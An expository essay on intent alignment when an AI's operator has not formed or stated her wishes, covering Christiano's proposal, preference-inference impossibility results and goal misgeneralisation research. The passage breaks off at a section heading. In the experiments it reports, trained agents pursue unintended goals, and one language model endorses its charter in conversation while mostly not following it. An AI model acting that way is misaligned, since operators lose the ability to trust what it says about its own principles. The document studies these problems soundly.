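# Intent alignment when the operator's wishes are unclear: novel and complex situations

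## Intent alignment and the plan to let people deliberate while AIs compete

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. The operator is the person or group the AI acts for, whom lawyers and economists would call the "principal". Researchers care about intent alignment because AI systems may come to do most of the world's important thinking, and if those systems were working towards something else, people could lose their say over the future. The problem is simplest when the operator wants some particular thing and the difficulty is getting the AI to pursue it. In a strange or complicated enough situation, the AI may be unable to tell what its operator wants, and the operator may not know either.

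That gap matters most for a proposal by Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center. In 2021 he suggested that AIs could compete for money, power and security on people's behalf while those people take their time deciding what they want. Such an AI would act, perhaps for years, for someone who is still making up their mind.

### What the definition covers

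Christiano set out his definition in April 2018. Writing A for the AI and H for the human operator, he counted A as aligned when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." At the time he used the bare word "alignment", and he later settled on "intent alignment", which helps to separate his meaning from broader ones on which an aligned AI is one that actually produces good outcomes. His model was a human assistant doing their level best for an employer. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction. They can fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it and not realise that the employer would mind. They might even build a misaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one. Christiano would still call the assistant aligned, because the word describes motives and leaves knowledge and ability out of it. An assistant who knew everything about the employer would make fewer mistakes and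 be more useful, but would be no more aligned than before. (At very low levels of ability the distinction stops making sense: if an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with the employer, there may be no fact about whether it is aligned with them.)

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described this as dividing the problem into two parts: building an AI that is trying to help, and then making it competent enough to succeed. The alternative is to define the behaviour people want and then build a system that optimises for it, which leaves no room for errors in the definition. Shah preferred Christiano's division because it places the most urgent difficulty in the first part, getting the AI to try to help. A well-motivated AI will still make mistakes, but it is much less likely to make one on the scale of human extinction.

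Wei Dai accepted that Christiano's distinction between alignment and competence was useful. But he thought that helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs, which both count as competence problems, were as pressing as any alignment problem. Vanessa Kosoy doubted that the boundary was firm, because an AI that starts from poor assumptions about human behaviour and infers an entirely wrong set of goals for its operator could be described either as trying to do what the operator wants and being mistaken, or as pursuing something unrelated. Shah replied that with full information most cases would be fairly clear, though he granted that some would not. On Christiano's definition, an AI that sincerely wants to help but cannot tell what its operator wants has a competence problem rather than an alignment problem, though this may be just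 as serious for the operator.

The definition also depends on how one reads "what H wants". Christiano meant it *de dicto*, a philosopher's term for taking a description as it stands, as opposed to *de re*, where the description picks out a particular thing. In his example, an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Read *de re*, "what H wants" picks out oranges, and the AI fails the test because it was not trying to get oranges. Christiano counts the AI as aligned because, read *de dicto*, it was trying to get whatever its operator wants and bought apples by mistake.

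The same aim determines whether the AI should have asked before going out. It should weigh how much the choice matters to the operator, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. It can get this wrong too, for instance by misjudging when an interruption is welcome and failing to ask when it should.

In the fruit case, though, the AI can be mistaken about what the operator wants, because the operator prefers oranges whether or not the AI knows it. The AI could find this out by asking. If the operator has never thought about the matter and has no preference, an AI that aims at whatever the operator wants has no target for that choice. The operator may still have wishes about how the AI should behave when they have no view, for instance that it should wait, and if so the AI can aim at those.

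Christiano wrote that the phrase "what H wants" was even more problematic than the word "trying", and that working out what it means, in a form that could guide an AI's behaviour, was itself part of the alignment problem. In the discussion that followed, he said he was using "want" in an idealised sense that is hard to define. He thought ordinary English already leans this way, since most people would say a helper made a mistake if they tried to get someone what they wanted but overlooked a consideration that would completely change that person's mind. The idealised sense comes close to what later sections call preferences-on-reflection, meaning what the operator would want after thinking well and with good information. It gives an answer in more cases, but requires the AI to find an answer that the operator has not yet reached.

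Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to keep its operator informed and able to correct it or shut it down. A corrigible AI would not take an irreversible step that it expected its operator to forbid.

### Handing the competition to AIs

Christiano did not think that aligning AIs would be enough to make the future go well. In December 2021 Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, asked him about the risks AI poses to humanity. Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, after accounting for the chance that the failure never happens. Among the other risks, he was most scared that people would go wrong while working out what they want and how they should live together. In his view, societies do not get many tries at this. A society that has gone wrong will by then be content with where it is, and there is nobody outside it to notice the error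 and start again. He said that if someone told him a world with AI and a world without it would reach different views of what is good, he would not know which to trust.

In an exchange with Dai, Christiano guessed that people might lose about 10% of the future's potential value through failures of deliberation that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through failures that are harder to avoid. Dai guessed well over half. Neither figure rests on data, and both men acknowledged this about parts of the argument. By Christiano's estimates, bad deliberation would reduce the future's value about as much as misaligned AI would.

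Christiano used "deliberation" to mean people working out what they want by thinking, learning about the world, talking with one another and settling their disagreements. Competition covers making money, building infrastructure, political manoeuvring, advertising and war. The two interfere with each other. People under pressure to win will hand decisions to the first available AI and adopt whichever ideas spread most easily, while people deliberating well would delegate only when they trusted an AI's judgement more than their own. Christiano expected competition to grow faster and more complex as AIs took it over, and he worried that it would change people's values as well. He wanted to decouple the two, so that competition could go on without affecting what deliberation concludes.

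His example is Alice and Bob, two rivals who also disagree about what the world should be like. Without AI, they can separate deliberation from competition only a little. They might fight now and plan to deliberate later, but by then years of fighting will have changed them both, and their deliberation will partly reflect those changes.

With aligned AIs, Alice and Bob can each leave the competing to an AI, which makes money for its operator, fights for them if necessary, and keeps them safe. Each AI builds up flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose use its operator can decide later. The plan relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that AIs working for people can gain such influence about as well as any rival AI can. As the AIs improve, Alice's and Bob's own contributions to the competition become negligible, so they give up nothing by withdrawing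 from it and spending their time deliberating instead. When Alice has a clearer idea of what she wants, she directs her AI to use the influence it has kept for her, and Bob does the same.

The arrangement works only if the AIs can both compete effectively for Alice and Bob and protect them from the competition's harmful effects. If they can, the conclusions Alice and Bob reach should depend very little on the competition. If the AIs are misaligned, competition interferes with their deliberation more than it did before, because Alice's best way to compete may be to empower AIs that end up competing with her.

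Christiano pictured the human side of this as slow and rather ordinary. People would keep talking and thinking, gradually refine their norms, and raise new generations, and they would put off altering their own minds until they were confident of doing it well. He had imagined this taking at least ten years and perhaps as long as a generation, though he conceded that this might not be realistic. Meanwhile, the world around them would be changing much faster because of AI. He told Filan that he expected large changes to take a couple of years and then a couple of months, with much of the activity beyond human involvement or understanding, and that things would go well only if AI systems were looking out for human interests throughout.

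A more obvious way to protect deliberation is for Alice and Bob to agree to pause their competition until they have worked out what they want. Christiano did not dismiss this, but he thought it would be difficult, since the agreement would have to halt both the fighting and any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. He proposed decoupling partly as a stopgap in case a pause isn't achievable. In his terms, a pause is a special case of decoupling in which deliberation finishes before competition starts.

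During a real pause, few important decisions come up, so an operator's wishes can stay half-formed without much harm. Under Christiano's plan, however, the AIs keep making decisions throughout, buying, selling, building, threatening and signing agreements for people who have withdrawn because they do not yet know what they want.

### The objection

A commenter on the 2021 essay raised this problem, starting from a weakness that Christiano had admitted. People need to talk to each other to deliberate, but the same conversations give them chances to manipulate each other. Christiano said he saw no clean answer to that and did not think intent alignment supplied one. The commenter pointed out that intent-aligned AIs give people an incentive to manipulate each other. If Alice's AI does whatever Alice intends, a rival who can change her intentions can also redirect her AI's efforts.

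The commenter then described a second problem, which can arise even if no one manipulates the operator. Once circumstances become strange or complicated enough, the operator's intention "may not be well-defined". She may have no idea what she wants, and her AI may have no reliable way of working it out. Clarifying what she really wants then seems to require more deliberation, which the plan was supposed to shield from competition. When a competing AI meets a question that only its operator's deliberation could answer, it can carry on without an answer, or it can ask her, in which case competition starts to determine what she deliberates about and how long she has.

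The AI in the objection fully meets Christiano's 2018 definition of intent alignment, and making it better at inferring its operator's wishes helps only when the operator has formed some. But the comment treats two situations as one, and they may need different remedies. An operator who knows what she wants but hasn't told the AI can settle the matter with a short answer. An operator who doesn't know has to think first, and the objection that clarification brings back deliberation applies fully only to her.

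The commenter expected such situations to multiply, because unlimited competition tends to spread into more of life and grow stranger as it goes. Arms races have this tendency. So does the advantage of surprise, since a competitor can gain by acting in ways that don't fit an opponent's categories. Technology also keeps advancing under Christiano's plan, and it brings choices that nobody has had reason to consider before. The commenter had in mind state-run disinformation campaigns on social media, and predicted that the human operators would soon be overwhelmed and swept up in the conflict unless there were strong limits on it. This prediction is an intuition. The commenter didn't estimate how often an AI would face such decisions, and the damage to Christiano's plan depends heavily on their frequency.

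### A contract with an hour to run

In a hypothetical case, Alice has withdrawn to deliberate while her AI manages her affairs. Another party offers the AI a contract that would permanently commit a fifth of Alice's computing capacity to running digital minds (minds that exist as software) in return for a security guarantee for her. The AI must reply within an hour, and Alice has never considered whether such minds matter morally.

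Alice's AI can estimate what the computing capacity is worth, how likely an attack is and how far the guarantee would reduce the danger. It may also have years of evidence about her tastes, politics and attitude to risk. But it cannot infer what she thinks about digital minds, because she has no view yet. If they matter morally, the contract might do enormous good, or enormous harm if the minds would lead miserable lives. If they don't, it is an expensive way to buy protection. Because the commitment is permanent, Alice cannot correct it when she eventually deliberates about the question.

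Refusing also carries risks. Part of her AI's job is to keep her safe, and without the guarantee she may lose the quiet she was counting on to think such questions through. Her AI could interrupt her, but she would then have most of an hour to form a view on the moral standing of digital minds, a subject she had not chosen to take up, and her own security would depend on the answer.

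## Why an AI may be unable to tell what its operator wants

In the contract case, Alice's AI cannot infer her view of digital minds because she has no view. With small changes to the case, the AI would be equally unable to tell what she wants, but for other reasons.

Suppose Alice decided ten years ago that nobody should run digital minds for hire. She told a friend but never told her AI. Alice does have an intention, but it is hidden from the AI. She or the friend could reveal it in one sentence.

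Suppose instead that the AI has a complete record of the contracts Alice has accepted and refused, and that she has turned down every permanent commitment anyone offered her. She may value the freedom to change her mind, in which case the AI should refuse this contract too. Or long commitments may frighten her, and if she looked back calmly, she would consider most of those refusals mistakes. The record fits both explanations, and so would a longer record of the same kind, which means the AI cannot tell from such evidence what she wants.

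In the original story her intention is unformed, and no amount of evidence about her present wishes would supply the answer.

A single decision can involve all of these. Alice may never have mentioned the most she would pay for security, her history of caution could come from good sense or from anxiety, and she may have no opinion about digital minds.

### One pattern of behaviour, many possible wishes

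Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, try to infer what people want from what they do. They usually represent those wants as a reward function, which scores how desirable each action is in each situation. They have long known that behaviour does not fully determine this function. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling all the scores, for instance, leaves the best action the same. Some arises because the observer has watched the person in too few surroundings, and watching her in more of them will clear it up.

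Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, described a more stubborn kind of ambiguity, which arises because people make mistakes. If Alice always did what was best by her own lights, an observer could read her wants off her actions. Since she doesn't, the observer has to know how she gets from wants to actions as well. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of her the planner. It takes a reward function and turns it into a policy, a complete list of what she does in each situation. Writing R for the reward function, p for the planner and π for the policy, a pair (p, R) explains Alice's behaviour when

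p(R) = π.

The observer sees only the policy π and has to recover both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann made the task as easy as they could by assuming that the observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up. The task is still impossible without further assumptions, because any reward function can produce π when paired with some planner.

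Suppose that Alice buys insurance whenever someone offers it. One possible explanation is that she is a perfect planner, who always takes the action with the highest score. If whatever she actually does in each situation scores 1 and everything else scores 0, this explanation fits her behaviour exactly. It also implies that she has never made a mistake, and that even the purchases she regretted were what she wanted.

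Alice's planner might instead be indifferent, producing the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. The scores can then all be zero, in which case Alice wants nothing and buys insurance by reflex.

Alternatively, Alice's planner might be perverse, meaning that it always picks the action with the lowest score. If the rewards are reversed, so that whatever she does scores −1 and everything else scores 0, a perverse planner also produces exactly what she does. On this account, Alice hates being insured but buys insurance every time because she reliably does the opposite of what she wants.

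All of these pairs predict the same purchases, but they would lead an AI to treat her very differently. An AI that took her for a perfect planner would repeat her errors. One that took her for a perverse planner would cancel her insurance, believing that this helped her. Armstrong and Mindermann also drew on an earlier theorem about the damage this ambiguity can do, measured as regret, which is the gap between the best result available under the operator's true reward function and the result the AI gets. If an AI cannot rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its regret under at least one of them is at least half the worst possible.

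### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists face a similar difficulty, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they usually deal with it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether the same preference would rule out the perverse Alice, as her contrived appearance suggests it might. They measured simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

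No pair that explains Alice's behaviour, π, can be much shorter than a description of π, because applying the planner to the reward function gives back π. The absurd pairs add only a few lines of code to that description. The indifferent planner needs an instruction to ignore the reward. The perfect planner needs a rule that scores 1 for following π and an instruction to pick the highest score.

A sensible explanation of Alice also has to separate her mistakes from her choices and give the size of each mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A faithful account of a person would have to give the strength of this bias and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A record of what Alice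 paid lacks this information because it doesn't show what she would have paid without the bias.

Reversing the sign of the rewards in the correct pair, and making the planner aim for the lowest score instead of the highest, also leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the two reversals cancel. This adds only two minus signs to the program. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore cannot distinguish an Alice who wants security, and pursues it with ordinary human mistakes, from an Alice who wants danger and is extremely bad at finding it.

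Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd pairs are among the simplest, provided the programming language is a reasonable one. The condition is needed because a language could be designed to give the correct pair a one-character name. They only conjectured that sensible explanations are more complex, citing how much judgements about rationality vary. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some switched sides after hearing an argument. The reversal does not depend on this conjecture, because even if the sensible account of Alice were the shortest available, its mirror image would be nearly as short.

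People work out what others want every day, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. They called them normative assumptions because these concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They compared the need for them to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be purely from what is.

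The normative assumption that researchers use most often is that people are noisily rational. In the standard version, known as Boltzmann rationality, the probability that someone chooses an option c rises with the exponential of its expected value to them:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]).

Here U is the person's utility, or how much they value an outcome, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to picking the better one every time. Requiring β to be positive rules out both the perverse Alice and the indifferent one.

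The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random slips that average out over time, but many human mistakes lean consistently one way. If Alice has refused a hundred long contracts out of nerves, an AI using this model will conclude that she cares a great deal about flexibility. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) favour a different assumption, resource rationality, which means that people make fairly good use of limited time, memory and attention. An AI that assumed this would give more weight to the refusals Alice slept on than to those she made in a hurry. It would also expect the kinds of mistake that a lack of time or attention causes, and would have little reason to suspect that she wants the opposite of everything she pursues. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, but they do not prove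 it.

Any such assumption can be wrong about a particular person. Some people discount the future unevenly, so they plan to save next year and then spend when next year comes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that behaviour alone generally does not reveal enough about such people to identify the best policy for them. A broader theoretical study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), examined how much ambiguity various models of behaviour leave and how much error they tolerate. It describes removing all ambiguity and error from this kind of inference as unrealistic, except possibly in very narrow domains. That exception would not cover an AI that runs someone's affairs for years while the world changes.

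The AI can still work out that Alice would rather be alive than dead, because fairly modest assumptions rule out the extreme pairs. More ordinary cases remain hard, where the AI has to decide whether a habit reflects something she values or a weakness she would like help with. In the contract case, it needs to know which of these explains her refusals.

### Wishes that agree until something new happens

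Armstrong and Mindermann assumed an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation. A real AI has watched its operator only in the situations that have come up. So even if Alice never made a mistake, her AI might still be unable to tell which of two wishes she has, because she has not yet faced a situation where they would lead her to act differently.

| Decision | If Alice wants her property protected | If Alice wants to keep her choices open |
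|---|---|---|
| Insure the data centre for a year | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a second copy of her records | Yes | Yes |
| Lend half her savings to a risky firm for ten years | No | No |
| Commit a fifth of her computing capacity for ever in return for a security guarantee | Yes | No |

Alice could have made thousands of decisions like those in the first three rows, and a model of her built on either wish would have predicted all of them. The two models' predictions differ only on the contract. The AI therefore can't tell which model to trust from their accuracy on past cases, which is the natural test of whether it understands her.

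The same pattern appears when developers train AI systems. Two goals can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. An agent that has learned the unintended goal may pursue it capably in new surroundings, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes some classic demonstrations. In a video game called CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agents learned to head right instead of looking for the coin. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests and trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, they collected every key, although half were useless.

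*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what determines which goal a model pursues. In its experiments, language models acted as dispatchers who chose which of five trading ships to send on a route. A dispatcher could aim for the highest profit (Coin) or follow a charter of seven rules (Charter). The researchers first trained one copy of a model on a large collection of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who seek profit. They then gave both copies the same 8,192 practice examples, and in every example the same ship was the best choice under both Coin and Charter.

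In later cases where the two motives conflicted, the Charter copy followed the Charter 90% of the time and the Coin copy chose profit 92% of the time. Both had practised on identical examples, so the difference came from how each copy was already inclined to interpret examples that fit either motive. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer similarly has to rely on assumptions to interpret behaviour.

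That influence was fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The Charter copy then followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the Coin copy's rate of choosing profit fell to 46%. Yet in ordinary conversation the altered Charter copy discussed and endorsed the Charter about as often as the unaltered one, so an operator who asked about its principles would have learned very little about how it would act.

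The researchers also tried practice examples that taught only five of the seven rules, this time with every example favouring the Charter. A model that had read the Charter documents followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not. In a smaller model, reading the documents raised the rate from 26% to 37%. So a general description of what someone wants helped the models follow rules missing from the practice examples, but not reliably. Baines and colleagues based their methods on public knowledge of the technique and caution that AI companies may apply it differently.

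Behaviour in unfamiliar cases can also look purposeful when nobody chose the purpose. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 simple agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some learned one target and others learned two in succession. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairings, many of which included colours or shapes the agent had never met. The agents chose consistently enough that, for about 90% of the pairings held back for testing, a ranking of objects fitted to each agent's choices correctly predicted which object it would pick more often.

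In these rankings, shape generally mattered more than colour. Values from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and when the two targets shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the final ranking considerably. Mazes with coloured shapes are very different from managing an estate, but the experiment gives a reason not to treat an AI's confident and consistent handling of a strange situation as proof that it is following its operator's wishes.

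How far a learned behaviour spreads may also depend on something incidental, such as the context in which the model learned it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports experiments on four behaviours in two language models. A behaviour learned in a special context spread less widely the further that context was from the model's default persona. This gives a rough ranking of which behaviours will spread, but no guarantee about any particular one.

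Most of these experiments concern the goals that AIs themselves acquire. An intent-aligned AI already has the right goal, which is to do what Alice wants, but its beliefs about what she wants may generalise badly. It is still in a better position than an AI that has simply learned to head right, which will carry on doing so. Because it is trying to serve Alice, it has a reason to notice that two interpretations of her wishes fit the record equally well, and to be careful when they disagree. But it can do this only if it has thought of both.

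Tests of reward models also give direct evidence of how well AI systems learn what people want. Developers often use reward models to train language models, scoring responses by how much people would like them. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on requests for which different users would want differently written answers, and the best model picked the right response 49.27% of the time. A reward model can therefore be good at predicting what people like in general but poor at predicting what a particular person wants now. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the related point that the ratings used in training usually record how good a response is of its kind, such as how well it follows an instruction. There is no reason to expect such ratings to show what would be good for the user's life as a whole. Similarly, an AI that has spent years watching Alice trade price against quality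 in her shopping may still know little about how she would trade security against the welfare of digital minds.

One remedy is to look for cases in which the candidate wishes call for different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing training situations in this way reduced goal misgeneralisation. Alice's AI could similarly ask her about hypothetical contracts before she withdraws. But somebody has to think of the distinguishing case in advance, and the situations at issue are the ones nobody foresaw. Alice may also never have needed to choose between protection and keeping her options open, and so may not know which she cares about more.

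### When there is no settled wish to find

Psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence that people often form a preference when someone asks for it, rather than reporting one they already had, as economists often assume. In experiments beginning in the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets of similar overall value, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet, yet demanded a higher price to sell the riskier one. Their choices and their prices suggested opposite preferences, and it is hard to say which they "really" had. The anchoring experiments are consistent with this, as are surveys in which people report different values depending on the order of the questions.

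Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, and they model this in three steps. A person first evaluates the options in several separate ways, asking for example whether each is safe, fair or kind. She then commensurates these judgements, or weighs them against one another, to rank the options overall where she can. Finally, she decides. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people often act from habit without going through these steps.

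Under this model, Alice can evaluate the contract's guarantee as protection, but not yet as a way of treating digital minds, because she has never asked whether they can suffer or whether anyone owes them anything. Nor has she weighed such an obligation against her own safety. Her AI may know each of her existing values perfectly and still be unable to calculate her answer, because it depends on a weighing she has not done.

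Some economists dispute that people lack stable preferences in cases like these. In 1996, Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. Someone new to a market chooses erratically at first and more consistently with experience. This seems right for many everyday goods, and it would mean that some intentions that seem unformed are actually undiscovered. But it helps little with the contract, because Alice will sign it once or not at all, and she won't get feedback on whether digital minds matter.

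Even careful thought may not produce a complete ranking of the options. A person's preferences are incomplete when she neither prefers one of two options nor regards them as equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security without political freedom. The options are good and bad in such different ways that it may make no sense to call one better.

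A small bonus will usually distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from indifference. If she is indifferent between two job offers, adding a hundred pounds to one should settle the matter. If she is torn between life as a judge and life as a musician, an extra hundred pounds won't help her choose. A utility function can't represent this second case, because it gives each option a single number, so one option must rank higher or the two must be equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experimental work which found that people have such gaps. An AI that fills them in with its own numbers may steadily steer its operator towards one kind of life before she has formed a preference between the two.

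Defenders of complete preferences reply that people who cannot compare some options are open to exploitation. Suppose Alice prefers a contract to the same contract with a small extra fee, but cannot compare either version with a quite different contract. If she holds the version without the fee, a trader can persuade her to swap it for the different contract, which she doesn't think is worse, and then to swap that for the version with the fee. Each trade looks acceptable to her, but she ends up with something plainly worse than what she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, answer that she can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. This rule blocks the second trade without requiring her to compare every pair of options. Their answer seems sound as far as it goes. It shows that incomplete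 preferences need not be foolish, so an AI is not generally justified in filling in the gaps on its operator's behalf.

But the rule protects Alice only against losing by her own standards, and it doesn't determine what her AI should do within the hour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant facing a hard choice should help the person make an informed decision and stay neutral about which option is best. Alice's AI can't be neutral in practice, because letting the hour run out is a refusal.

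Even if an operator leaves her AI general instructions for when she is unavailable, their words may have no settled application to a case she didn't foresee. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this "open texture" in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". He imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size. Existing usage doesn't settle whether it is still a cat, because nobody has ever had to use the word for such a thing. Waismann distinguished this from ordinary vagueness, since a word like "heap" already has unclear borders in everyday use, while "cat" works well until something extraordinary happens.

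H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers motor cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that lawmakers cannot foresee all the facts, and that their aims are partly indeterminate as a result. The lawmakers in his example wanted quiet in the park and had never weighed it against a child's pleasure in a toy. When the case comes up, somebody has to choose between the two, and Hart thought that this choice makes the original aim more definite.

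Suppose Alice left her AI the instruction "never make money by harming people". It served well for years, but now the AI has to decide whether a digital mind counts as a person. The word "people" does not settle this, and on Hart's view Alice's purpose may not settle it either. She was thinking of human beings because there was nobody else to think of when she wrote the instruction. An AI that treats this as a question about what she meant could search her letters indefinitely without finding an answer.

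Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, would have denied that the AI has run out of guidance. He argued that even hard legal cases generally have a right answer, which a judge can find by asking which reading best fits and justifies the law as a whole. By analogy, Alice's AI could ask which reading of "people" makes best sense of everything else she believes. If she cares about animals because they can suffer, that is some reason to include digital minds that can suffer. This method would often narrow the range of answers, but not always to one. Alice may also care about human beings because of a shared history and way of life, which would favor excluding digital minds. Which of these commitments she would keep after more thought is a question about her preferences-on-reflection.

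### How much a good understanding of people would solve

Modern language models understand people well in general, but that doesn't always tell them what a particular operator wants. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and they seldom need to be told that a person who asks for a quick route to the airport also wants a safe one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that such models may capture much of the meaning of words like "helpful" and "honest", although they thought the models would be poor stand-ins for human beings on their own. Models have improved since then. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that further training can bring their answers closer to the spread of opinion in a population, including on examples outside the training data. That work used opinion surveys and questions from the game show *Family Feud*,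 both of which concern what groups of people think. A model could correctly predict that 60% of a population would refuse a contract and still not know whether its operator would.

The reply is largely right about hidden intentions. Most of what operators leave unsaid is ordinary, and a system that knows what people ordinarily want can fill it in. The system still wouldn't know about Alice's unusual decision of ten years ago, because only she and her friend know about it, but she could tell the system in a sentence.

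A good understanding of people also removes the most alarming part of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Novels, letters and advice columns are full of judgements about what people want and how they go wrong in pursuing it. A model that treats these judgements as mostly true thereby gains normative assumptions, and it will not mistake Alice for someone who secretly hates being safe. But it gains only the assumptions that people generally share, and people disagree about where values end and weaknesses begin. It may have learned that some people refuse long contracts on principle and others out of fear, yet be unable to tell which is true of Alice. General knowledge also can't show which of two wishes she holds when both fit everything she has done, unless most people with her history want the same thing.

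Understanding Alice better does not let an AI determine what she wants if she has not yet formed an intention. Suppose a model could predict everything she would say in any circumstances, which is close to the knowledge that Armstrong and Mindermann granted their observer. It predicts that she will sign if someone interrupts her now and begins with the risk of attack, but refuse if the same person begins with the possible suffering of the digital minds. After ten years of thought, she might reach either conclusion, depending on whom she talked to and what she read first. Even if all these predictions are correct, the model would still have to choose which of them, if any, to treat as what Alice wants.

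## Whether clarifying the operator's wishes undoes the separation

If Alice's AI cannot work out what she wants, it can ask her, and she will then have to think about digital minds. The commenter on Christiano's essay suspected that this defeats the purpose of the plan. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AIs that compete for people will keep meeting decisions that depend on wishes their operators have not formed.
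2. Only an operator's own deliberation can supply the missing wish.
3. The AI needs the answer while the competition is still going on.
4. Deliberation that competition has called for is no longer separate from competition.

If all four premises are true, the AI's questions will gradually draw Alice back into the struggle she had left.

### Where the argument can fail

The contract shows that such decisions can arise, but they may be rarer than the strangeness of the competition suggests. The commenter expected competition to keep growing stranger, but much of this strangeness concerns means. Suppose a rival attacks Alice's data centres with a technique no human understands. Her AI has a hard problem but no reason to consult her, because she wants the attack to fail whatever the technique is. New technology more often raises questions about ends. For example, nobody needed a view on running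 digital minds for hire until it became possible. The premise therefore depends on how fast new questions about ends arise, and that rate could rise much less than the strangeness of the competition. State disinformation campaigns, which the commenter had in mind, are hard to classify because the techniques are only means but their target is what people think.

Alice's AI might avoid having to ask her by predicting what she would conclude, following a rule she had laid down in advance, or choosing something she could reverse later. The claim that only deliberation can supply the missing wish is therefore too strong. But none of these options works for the contract, because the prediction varies with whom she talks to first, her rules don't clearly cover the contract, and the contract is permanent.

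The premise about timing holds only when delay has a downside. Alice's AI can, for example, put off for years the question of what she will eventually do with her wealth. Christiano's plan is to put off as many questions as possible in this way. In a separate discussion with Dai, he described the aim as deferring moral deliberation until after the period of fastest technological change. The objection loses its force to the extent that moral questions can wait. But some can't, and rivals have an incentive to make offers that require a quick answer.

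Whether the objection succeeds depends on the remaining claim, that deliberation stops being separate as soon as competition makes it necessary.

### When deliberation stays separate

A clarifying question breaks the separation only if it lets the competition change Alice's conclusion. Making her deliberate does not break it by itself, because she deliberates throughout under Christiano's plan.

Christiano gave no formula for this, but his condition translates easily into one about probabilities. Let S be Alice's starting point, meaning her values, knowledge and habits of thought when she withdraws. Let C be the events of the competition, such as the offers and attacks she faces and who is winning. Let V be the conclusion she finally reaches. The arrangement screens off her deliberation when

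P(V | S, C) = P(V | S).

The separation holds if, once we know where Alice started, knowing how the competition went doesn't help us predict where she will end up. Suppose that, given her starting point, she has a 60% chance of eventually deciding that digital minds matter morally. If the chance is still 60% when somebody offers her the contract, the separation has held, even though the offer made her take up the subject this week instead of ten years from now. If the chance drops to 35% because she is frightened and wants the guarantee, the separation has failed.

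The condition is too strict in one respect, because Alice's conclusion could depend on the competition for a good reason. Competing firms may discover facts about digital minds, for instance that some of them show every sign of suffering, and Alice ought to change her mind when she learns such things. One could allow for this by conditioning both sides on the evidence E, so that the requirement becomes P(V | S, E, C) = P(V | S, E). But competitors also decide which facts to look for and which to publish, so the evidence that reaches Alice may be accurate but one-sided.

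The condition is also too weak to guarantee good deliberation, because someone who has already made up her mind and will never listen to anybody satisfies it.

No real arrangement would meet the condition exactly. The important questions are how far the competition shifts people's conclusions and whether they would mind the shift if they understood it. So the last premise is false as a general claim, but the objection holds in a weaker form, because questions that an AI asks during a competition may well shift the answers.

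### How competition can shape the answer

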